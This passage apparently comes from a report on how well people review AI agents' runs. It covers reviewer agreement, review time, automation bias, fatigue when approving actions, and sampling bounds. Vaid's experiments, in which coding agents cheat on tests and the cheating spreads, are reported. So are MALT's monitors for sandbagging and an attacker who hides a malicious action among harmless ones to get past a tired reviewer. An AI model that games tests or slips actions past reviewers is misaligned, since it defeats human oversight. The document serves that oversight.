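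The students then classified each of the 331 non-critical errors as repaired later, persisting until the end, or uncorrected but without effect. Agreement fell to a kappa of 0.378, probably because a reviewer has to search the rest of the run for any later use of the mistaken content. The paper reports that 62% of these errors were later repaired, but this figure should be treated with caution. The stated rule was to keep a label only if all three students agreed, yet the paper reports labels for all 331 errors, which is hard to reconcile with such a low kappa.

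Agreement was much higher in the benchmark that Qi and colleagues later built. Three reviewers labelled the critical step in each run, and kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Two people choosing from so many steps would rarely pick the same one by chance, so these kappas are almost the same as the percentages of pairs that agreed and are roughly comparable with the 40.3% in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

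However, the two groups worked under different conditions. The reviewers for Qi and colleagues were told details of the failure, such as which tests had failed, and saw the critical step proposed by each of three AI models. No model's proposals matched more than 77% of the final labels, so the reviewers did not simply copy one model. But people who see the same suggestions may agree more often without being more accurate. The customer-service runs were also much shorter. The studies can't separate these effects. In addition, the coding figure leaves out the runs on which the reviewers disagreed most.

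In both studies, the reviewers knew that every run had failed. Someone checking an apparently successful run doesn't have that warning.

### How long does a review take?

Run records are often too long for anyone to read in full. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. These runs averaged 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 49,000 English words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three-quarters of the tokens came from the agent's tools, mostly as search results and web pages.

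Four annotators had to label more than a thousand of these runs, so an AI model proposed regions where the critical error might be. The annotators verified, corrected or rejected each proposal. Because only one person labelled each run, the study has no figure for agreement between people.

Two other studies report review times for narrower tasks. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, examined 225 runs of agents doing simulated industrial maintenance work. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had professional data scientists judge an AI model's criticisms of agents' steps. The times below are for one person reviewing one run:

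| Study and type of run | What the reviewer did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Badave and colleagues: industrial maintenance | Looked for invented or unsupported content, classified it and located it | 8 to 12 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues: customer service | Judged an AI model's criticisms of particular steps | About 20 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues: data science | Judged an AI model's criticisms of particular steps | About 30 minutes |
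| Zhang and colleagues: mixed tasks | Identified the responsible role and the root-cause step | 30 to 40 minutes |

Pisupati and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of about two hours per run on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The times depend on both the question and the length of the record, so an operator can't assume that investigating a complex coding run will take the 8 to 12 minutes found in the industrial study.

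Even 40 minutes may not be enough to read a whole run. The runs in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words of ordinary prose. Finishing one in 40 minutes would mean reading about 750 words a minute, around three times a normal pace. The students probably skimmed much of the material, used the summaries to decide where to look, or both. A sign-off on a run this long should therefore list the parts the person read, because "reviewed the transcript" could mean either a complete reading or a search for likely problems.

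Having two people review each run doubles the review time. At 30 minutes per review, two independent reviews of 1,000 runs would take 1,000 hours, not counting time spent resolving disagreements.

Both narrower studies report agreement figures that need careful interpretation. Pisupati and colleagues had three people review the same 15 runs and obtained a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. This measure compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

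α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

It works for any number of reviewers, even if some have not labelled every item. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The reviewers gave each criticism a model made one of three labels: correct, right place but wrong reason, or should not have been flagged. This is easier than searching a whole run for errors. The researchers also left out runs where no model had flagged anything. An alpha of 0.78 is therefore evidence that people can agree about a fault that has already been flagged, but not that they would find the same faults without help.

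Badave and colleagues report a kappa of 0.456 between an AI judge and the human reviewers. In one place they call it "inter-annotator agreement", but it doesn't measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another. The reviewers were supposed to work without the judge's verdict, but their files contained it, along with an instruction to ignore it at first, so some of them may have seen it too early.

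### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two reviewers who choose different steps can't both be right if there is only one correct answer. Agreement therefore limits how accurate reviewers can be on average. Let P be the share of pairs that agree. In the best case, both reviewers are right whenever they agree, and one of them is right whenever they disagree. Their average accuracy is then at most

P + (1 − P)/2 = (1 + P)/2.

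When two people disagree, at most one of them is right, so their agreement rate limits how accurate they can be on average. The maximum average accuracy is about 70% for the exact step, where agreement was 40.3%, and about 83% for the responsible role, where agreement was 66.1%. Agreement sets no minimum, because every pair that agreed could have agreed on a wrong answer.

An estimate below the maximum requires assumptions. If all reviewers were equally accurate, made independent mistakes and almost never chose the same wrong step, P would be close to the square of their accuracy. Agreement of 40.3% would then imply accuracy of about 63%. The true figure would be lower if reviewers made the same mistakes, for example by trusting the agent's confident explanation or missing an error that the AI summary left out.

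Groups can also agree on wrong answers. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, whenever a group of three readers missed an altered record, at least two of them had made the same mistake. The researchers knew the right answers because they had altered the records themselves.

Zhang and colleagues had no such answers, and they state that their agreement figures don't estimate the accuracy of the final labels. Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final check covered every run that remained in the benchmark. These steps may have made the final labels more accurate than a single student's, though how much more is unknown.

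Uncertain labels can still be good enough for comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues compared six automated methods for finding root causes, then repeated the comparison 10,000 times on the 294 runs with several labels. Each time, they replaced each run's final label with one student's original answer, chosen at random. The same method matched the most labels every time, so its lead didn't depend on how the experts had settled the disagreements. It matched 21.8% of the final labels, but the share of true causes it found could be higher or lower.

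People who test automated monitors face the same problem. METR had begun using AI models to look for behaviour that could distort its evaluations, such as exploiting flaws in the scoring or deliberately underperforming, but had no reliable set of examples for testing those monitors. Its dataset *MALT* (2025), short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, provides one. It includes runs in which the behaviour arose naturally, runs in which researchers prompted it, and many confirmed benign runs for comparison.

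With a prompted run, the researchers know what they asked the model to do, although someone still has to confirm that it did so. With a natural run, the label depends more on the reviewer's interpretation. If the reviewer and the monitor both overlook the same misconduct, the run may enter the benign collection, where the monitor's miss counts as a correct answer. Anyone using "manually reviewed" labels as the correct answers also needs to know how many people read each transcript and how often they agreed, which the phrase leaves out.

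### What happens when researchers discard difficult runs?

Researchers who build benchmarks often remove ambiguous runs because each test question needs a correct answer. The agreement they report can therefore be higher than what reviewers achieved on the original set of runs.

Qi and colleagues began with 110 coding runs. In 24 of them, the three reviewers had chosen three different critical steps, so the researchers dropped those runs and calculated agreement on the other 86. On average, 66.7% of the pairs agreed. No pair agreed on any of the dropped runs, so the figure for all 110 would be

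66.7% × 86/110 ≈ 52%.

The published numbers also imply that all three reviewers agreed on only about 43 of the 86 remaining runs, or 39% of the original set. The paper discloses the exclusions in an appendix, but a reader who saw only the kappa of 0.67 would overestimate how well people locate errors in long coding runs.

Liang and colleagues discarded 431 of 1,674 failed runs, about a quarter. In some, the supposedly wrong answer was acceptable or the record was incomplete. In others, several independent errors had contributed about equally to the failure, so there was no single critical step. The remaining runs can be used to test whether a program can find a critical step, but not to estimate how often real failures have one.

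The rule for combining labels also affects which errors are counted. In their pilot study, Qi and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if all three students had marked it. If three reviewers each independently noticed 80% of real errors, all three would notice only about 51% of them (0.8³), while at least one would notice about 99% (1 − 0.2³). Requiring unanimity reduces the number of correct steps counted as wrong but misses many real errors. A reviewer looking for anything dangerous would do better to follow up every mark, even though more of the marks would be mistaken.

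To preserve some of the uncertainty, Liang and colleagues had annotators mark both the critical step and the smallest range of messages containing every equally defensible choice. An evidence chain could use the same format and place an error "between messages 40 and 44" when the record doesn't support a more precise location.

An investigator with only one incident can't discard it for being ambiguous. If three reviewers independently name three different steps as the cause, the chain should preserve all three answers and the evidence for each. The chain may still support the claim that the task failed, but the cause can't be settled until someone finds another record or reruns the agent with one of the suspected errors corrected.

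## Do reviewers notice faults when the work looks finished?

Unlike the reviewers in the annotation studies, a developer who receives finished code usually has no warning of a fault. They see passing tests and a confident summary, and have to decide whether to look further. When researchers planted faults in work of this kind, programmers left most of them in place and usually remained confident that the code was right.

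### An experiment with silent faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a blatant fault, such as returning nothing, which made the automatic checks fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault that broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. Participants couldn't hand in their work until the checks passed, and the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

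In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds. The faulty version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the reviewer in the earlier example had this success rate, the chance that the 20-link chain had no undetected faults would fall from 67% to about 28%.

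The 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund fault, but only one of 12 fixed a fault that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Average confidence was above 3.8 on every task. Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The paper gives no comparable rate for the blatant faults, and such a rate would mean little because the failed checks stopped participants from moving on.

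*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports similar overconfidence about assertions, a type of evidence that agents often produce. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches it. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49% accuracy, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment. Explanations in ordinary language gave no overall benefit. A reviewer who relies on an agent's tests may therefore have as much trouble spotting a bad test as spotting bad code.

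### What the participants checked

Few of the participants in the silent-fault experiment simply accepted the passing checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
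| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without a targeted test. They most often missed faults because they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five attempts, the participant misread an on-screen result that revealed the fault.

When participants examined a task-specific risk, they fixed the fault in 26 of 40 attempts, compared with 2 of the other 31. Stronger programmers may both choose better tests and understand the code better, so this doesn't establish that better tests caused the difference. The stages also depend partly on judgement. One author classified all the messages and test code, and a second author, who classified about a quarter of them, agreed 75% of the time.

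Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed only one of the two silent faults, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others. A sign-off that records the reviewer's confidence therefore adds little to an evidence chain. It would be much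 more useful to record the test the reviewer ran and the fault it could have exposed.

### Shortcuts in everyday review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents at work, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards, and the interviewers identified four shortcuts:

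- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct
- skimming the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the language or library was unfamiliar

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the answers agreed, although different AI models can make the same mistakes.

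The developers had practical reasons for these habits. Agents produced a lot of code, which took the developers longer to read than their own. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Not everyone took the shortcuts, and one developer described reading and approving every line of serious software.

The interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many faults they let through. The interviewers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, where skimming is less risky than in a run lasting several hours.

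Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, used logs instead of people's recollections. They examined 45 coding sessions from Khan's workstation and divided them into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. A program then looked for any check after the agent's last code edit, such as a test, a build or a run of the changed code. It found none in 224 (25.1%) of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code.

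To correct for the program's mistakes, Khan read a sample of 30 episodes from each group without knowing how the program had labelled them. Of the 30 labelled "unverified", 25 really had no check, as did one of the 30 labelled "verified". The corrected estimate is

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%,

with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%.

About one in four of these episodes ended unverified, although a person received the code every time. But the logs recorded only what the agent did. If Khan tested the code by hand in another window, the episode still counted as unverified. The agent's check counted as verification even if it failed or nobody looked at the result. The 23.4% therefore estimates how often one developer received code without a fresh check from the agent, not how often he accepted it without checking.

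### Automation bias and vigilance

Psychologists described these problems long before coding agents existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, who separated two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system didn't detect it, and a commission error when they follow the system's wrong advice. A reviewer who misses a silent fault after the checks have passed makes an omission error.

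Both errors occur in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct advice reduced errors by 58.8%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without any software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, as it did in the programming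 experiment, but didn't remove the problem.

Research on vigilance concerns how well people detect rare signals over a long period. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this research to experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948. His participants detected fewer brief signals as time passed, with a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

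Psychologists still disagree about what declines. One possibility is that people become worse at distinguishing signals from everything else. Another is that they become more reluctant to report a signal when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of signals that a person reports, F is the share of non-signals that they wrongly report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose H falls from 80% to 60%. If F also falls from 10% to 3%, d′ stays at about 2.1 and the person has merely become more cautious. If F stays at 10%, d′ falls to about 1.5, so the person has become worse at telling signals apart.

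In separate 1963 studies, Broadbent and Gregory found greater caution, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found worse discrimination. Klein and Feltmate suggest, as a third explanation, that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. An operator who counts only the faults its reviewers find can't tell which explanation applies, and the right remedy may depend on it. A reviewer who has become too cautious might need permission to report vague suspicions, while one who has stopped paying attention might need a break.

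The comparison with agent review has limits. Mackworth's participants waited for signals that appeared only briefly, whereas someone reading a transcript can slow down or go back.

### When more reviews make a system less safe

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person for approval. Asking more often may seem safer, but the extra requests may tire the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off with 125 example actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. A screening program gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and a simulated reviewer checks the rest. The reviewer's reliability at review number ℓ is

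r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, reaching 70% at the 40th and its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. With few requests, the screening program allows too many of them. With many, the tired reviewer approves them. The best rate lies in between:

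| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With C = 25 and a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. A policy that sent only 26% kept the chance at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

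These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the conclusion that more reviews eventually make the system less safe follows from that assumption. The formula also has no term for recovery, although Mackworth found that breaks restored performance. The percentages shouldn't guide real policies, because 83 of the 125 actions required approval or blocking, a much higher share than one would expect in ordinary work.

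The paper's figure for agreement about risk needs the same caution. It reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for three reviewers, but all three were an AI model playing cautious, pragmatic and compliance-strict personas. Turan presents this as a "noise floor" for judging screening programs. The kappa shows that the model's answers changed with the persona, but not how often people would disagree. The reference labels can't show that either, because they came from a single person.

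### Fewer and better requests

Even without a measured fatigue curve, there are reasons to ask people for approval less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, examined 290 reports, 80 of which involved actions that the system had approved automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead people to stop reviewing actions altogether.

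The remaining requests need to include enough evidence for a decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. A normal prompt would show an approved recipient and an ordinary file name.

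With such prompts, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth group, which saw the same facts as the third but with the file linked to the raw rows it came from, approved 24.2%. The benefit of arranging the evidence this way is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth group approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the third, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

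The linked display gave reviewers better evidence, but the median decision took 33 seconds, up from 16 with the normal prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. An operator who improves its prompts without reducing their number therefore asks for about twice as much of its reviewers' time.

### Asking for evidence that could reveal a fault

The silent-fault experiment suggests asking reviewers to name a requirement the agent may have broken, then run a test that would fail if the agent had broken it. For the refund task, "Which input would show that refunds work?" is a more useful prompt than "Have you checked the code?" Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such prompts, so we don't know how the prompts affect whether reviewers detect faults.

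According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, participants in a flight-simulation experiment performed better after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to verify the system. In another simulation, being responsible for overall performance or accuracy also reduced the bias. Having a second crew member did not reduce it, which suggests that a second reviewer is not a reliable substitute for a better check.

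### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

Operators also need to know whether their reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and watching for signs of fatigue, such as disagreeing with the agent less often or no longer asking for more information. But a reviewer may also disagree less because the agent has improved.

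Planted faults can separate these explanations because the operator knows the right answer. The share of planted faults a reviewer finds estimates their sensitivity, which is the share of real faults they detect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for companies that use agents to develop AI, and points to two existing versions in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results they don't know in advance.

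Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted faults to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose measuring the share of planted faults that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. To measure the reviewers separately, an operator would also have to plant faults directly in the material that reaches them.

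A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The choice of faults also matters, since success in the silent-fault experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. An operator should report sensitivity separately for each type of fault and include the types that would do the most damage.

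Planted faults may also help reviewers improve, because reviewers can be told what they missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the increase. The warning effect of a single blatant failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a blatant failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is tentative.

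The measured sensitivity will probably be too high. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The number of planted faults can also affect the result. In a 1960s vigilance experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets appeared in between 2% and 36% of trials. When targets were more common, people reported a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. An operator that plants many faults may therefore make the reviewer more alert but overestimate how many rare, real faults that reviewer would find.

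## How many runs must people review to support a claim about all of them?

An operator that knows its reviewers' sensitivity can calculate how many runs they need to read. The calculation is simplest when the reviewers find no faults.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a share p of an agent's runs contain a fault. Reviewers read a random sample of n runs and recognize every fault they see. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

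(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If people review n runs and find no faults, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would be clean. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied.

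The cost rises quickly as the claim becomes stronger. The hours below assume 30 minutes per run, which is within the range that the annotation studies reported:

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the last row would take one person more than eight years.

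An agent whose fault rate is below the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a sample of 29,956 runs would be free of faults only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would be free of faults 74% of the time. If reviewers find one fault, the operator can no longer claim that the rate is below the limit, although it may be. A plan that allows for one fault needs about 47,400 runs. The operator has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a sample until the result looks good makes the 95% figure wrong.

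The number of reviews needed depends little on the total number of runs. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 29,500 clean reviews if the agent has done a million runs and about 25,900 if it has done 100,000.

Sampling can't support the claim that no run contained a fault. If one run in a million is faulty, a sample of 29,956 has a 3% chance of including it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about animal disease, where certainty requires a perfect test of every animal. The claim about the March emails is of this kind, but software can check it by matching every email to a grant, so sampling is needed only for questions that require a person's judgement about each run.

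### Reviewers who miss faults

If reviewers detect a share s of the faults in front of them, they find one in a random run with probability sp instead of p. The bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(sn).

A reviewer who detects half of all faults has to read 59,914 runs without finding one to rule out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 hours. A reviewer who detects 39%, the share of silent faults that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, has to read about 76,800 runs.

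The sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the reviewer who found 16 of 20 planted faults has a sensitivity of 80%, people need to review about 37,400 runs. At 58%, the lower end of the confidence interval, they need to review about 51,600, and a cautious operator would plan for that number.

Sensitivity also depends on the type of fault. If reviewers detected only one in 12 faults of some type, as with the timetable fault in the programming experiment, they would have to review about 360,000 runs without finding any to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If they never recognized a type of fault, no number of reviews could rule it out.

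Having two people read each run is an inefficient way to improve the bound. Two independent reviewers who each detect half of all faults together detect 75%, so they need only about 39,900 runs, but this takes 79,900 readings, compared with 59,900 if each person reads different runs. A second reading is more useful for a run that matters individually, such as one under investigation.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. Veterinary epidemiologists have the same problem when they test a sample of animals to show that a disease is absent. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance that a random animal tests positive as

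p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp),

where Se is the test's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity, the share of healthy animals that test negative. A reviewer with a specificity of 99% would flag about 300 of 30,000 faultless runs. Someone would have to clear each of these against another record, and clearing a real fault by mistake would lower the sensitivity of the whole process.

### Screening a million runs

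A fault rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 100 bad runs in a million. To find them, an operator can have a program screen every run and send the suspicious ones to people. Anthropic used a two-stage scan of this type to look for incidents in its own records. Suppose the screen has 90% sensitivity and wrongly flags 1% of good runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
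| Good runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

People now have 10,089 runs to read, which takes about 5,000 hours instead of 500,000. Fewer than 1% of those runs are bad, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all runs are good. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 1,090 runs, which would take about 545 hours to read.

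Reviewers never see the ten bad runs that the screen missed. If they recognize only half of the 90 bad runs they read, they find 45 of the original 100.

In practice, the operator doesn't know that the screen missed ten. Reading flagged runs shows how many of the flags were correct, but the count of 90 would be the same whether the screen had missed ten bad runs or a thousand. Measuring the misses requires a random sample of the unflagged runs. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and find nothing, the zero-failure bound still allows nearly 990 bad runs among the rest. The screen's sensitivity could then be as low as

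90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%.

A clean sample of 30,000 would raise this minimum to just under half. Reviewers would need about 256,000 clean reviews to show that the screen missed fewer than ten, which is far more work than reading everything it flagged.

Estimating a screen's sensitivity with planted faults takes less work than sampling unflagged runs, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. Even a small sample of unflagged runs is worth reviewing because it can reveal a kind of fault that nobody expected.

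Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, combined screening and sampling to count cheating by coding agents. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and AI models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% were correct in the next six experiments. The AI models' own error rate is a further source of doubt.

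### Reviewing risky runs more often

A simple random sample gives every run the same chance of selection, although some runs could do much more harm than others. Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. Suppose 50,000 of the million runs could move money, and the operator can afford 3,000 reviews. If all of them are clean, the bounds are:

| How the operator uses 3,000 reviews | Fault rate in runs that could move money | Fault rate in all runs |
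|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 150 could move money) | below 2% | below 0.1% |
| 1,500 from each group | below 0.2% | below 0.19% |

The stratified sample gives a bound ten times tighter for the dangerous runs but almost twice as loose for all runs together. The overall bound is looser because the other 950,000 runs now get half as many reviews as all runs got before. The better sample depends on which claim the operator needs to support.

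When reviewers do find faults, the operator has to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose they read 10% of the runs that could move money and find four faults, then read 0.1% of the others and find one. The estimated total is

4/0.1 + 1/0.001 = 40 + 1,000 = 1,040.

The raw counts suggest that most of the faults are in the runs that could move money, but the weighted estimate suggests that most are in the other runs. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on one fault.

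Auditors also use value-weighted selection, which samples units of money instead of transactions. For agents, the operator would pick dollars at random and have people review the runs that moved them. If 3,000 sampled dollars all led to clean runs, the operator could say with 95% confidence that faulty runs had moved less than 0.1% of the money. This method would never select a run that moved no money, so the operator would need a separate sample to check those runs for faults such as leaked customer data.

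### What audit practice adds

The international standard on audit sampling, ISA 530, covers problems that the formulas leave out. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version, requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection and to obtain evidence that the population is complete. If an operator samples from its own log, the sample provides no evidence about runs that were never logged.

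Practical shortcuts can easily break the selection rule. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs but excluded seven records longer than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass. Six of the seven came from a collection of only 19 records. They disclosed the exclusion, but their findings can't be extended to the longest runs, which may worry operators most.

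Under the standard, an auditor testing whether a control worked must count a selected item as a deviation from that control if its documents are lost and no suitable alternative check exists. So the email tx-31, whose grant log the firm lost, would count against the firm, although this would not establish that anyone broke the policy. The rule removes the incentive to lose records, at least for items in the sample.

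ISA 530 allows an auditor to treat a fault as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the auditor must do extra work to obtain a high degree of certainty that the fault isn't typical of the rest. If several faults share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, the auditor may instead check every item that has it. For agents, the shared feature might be a model version or a tool.

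ISA 530 classes a reviewer's failure to recognize a fault as non-sampling risk. A larger sample doesn't make any one reviewer better at recognizing faults. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three related standards on audit evidence, but not to ISA 530.

### When one agent's fault spreads to others

Agents that read each other's work can copy each other's faults. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

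Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated.

The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results can't show how often such outbreaks happen in ordinary use.

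Randomly selecting which of last month's runs to review justifies a bound on that month's fault rate, even if faults spread from one run to another. Such spread becomes a problem when reviewers read many runs from a few teams, or when the operator extends the result to future runs.

Suppose reviewers read 300 runs from each of 100 teams, and faults within a team have a correlation of ρ = 0.1. The formula for correlated reviewers also gives a rough answer here, with m as the number of runs per team:

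n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 30,000 / 30.9 ≈ 970.

The 30,000 clean reviews then provide only as much evidence as about 970 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320. Reviewers can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because they need to find some faults to see whether faults cluster. They can avoid most of the problem by reading one run from each of many teams.

Vaid's networks show how badly a claim based on one problem can fail on another. On one of the two problems, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If we treated those results as independent evidence about the agents in general, we would put the cheating rate below 0.1%. On the other problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Because the networks covered only two problems, the sample size for a claim about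 new problems was closer to two than to 3,055.

### What operators do now

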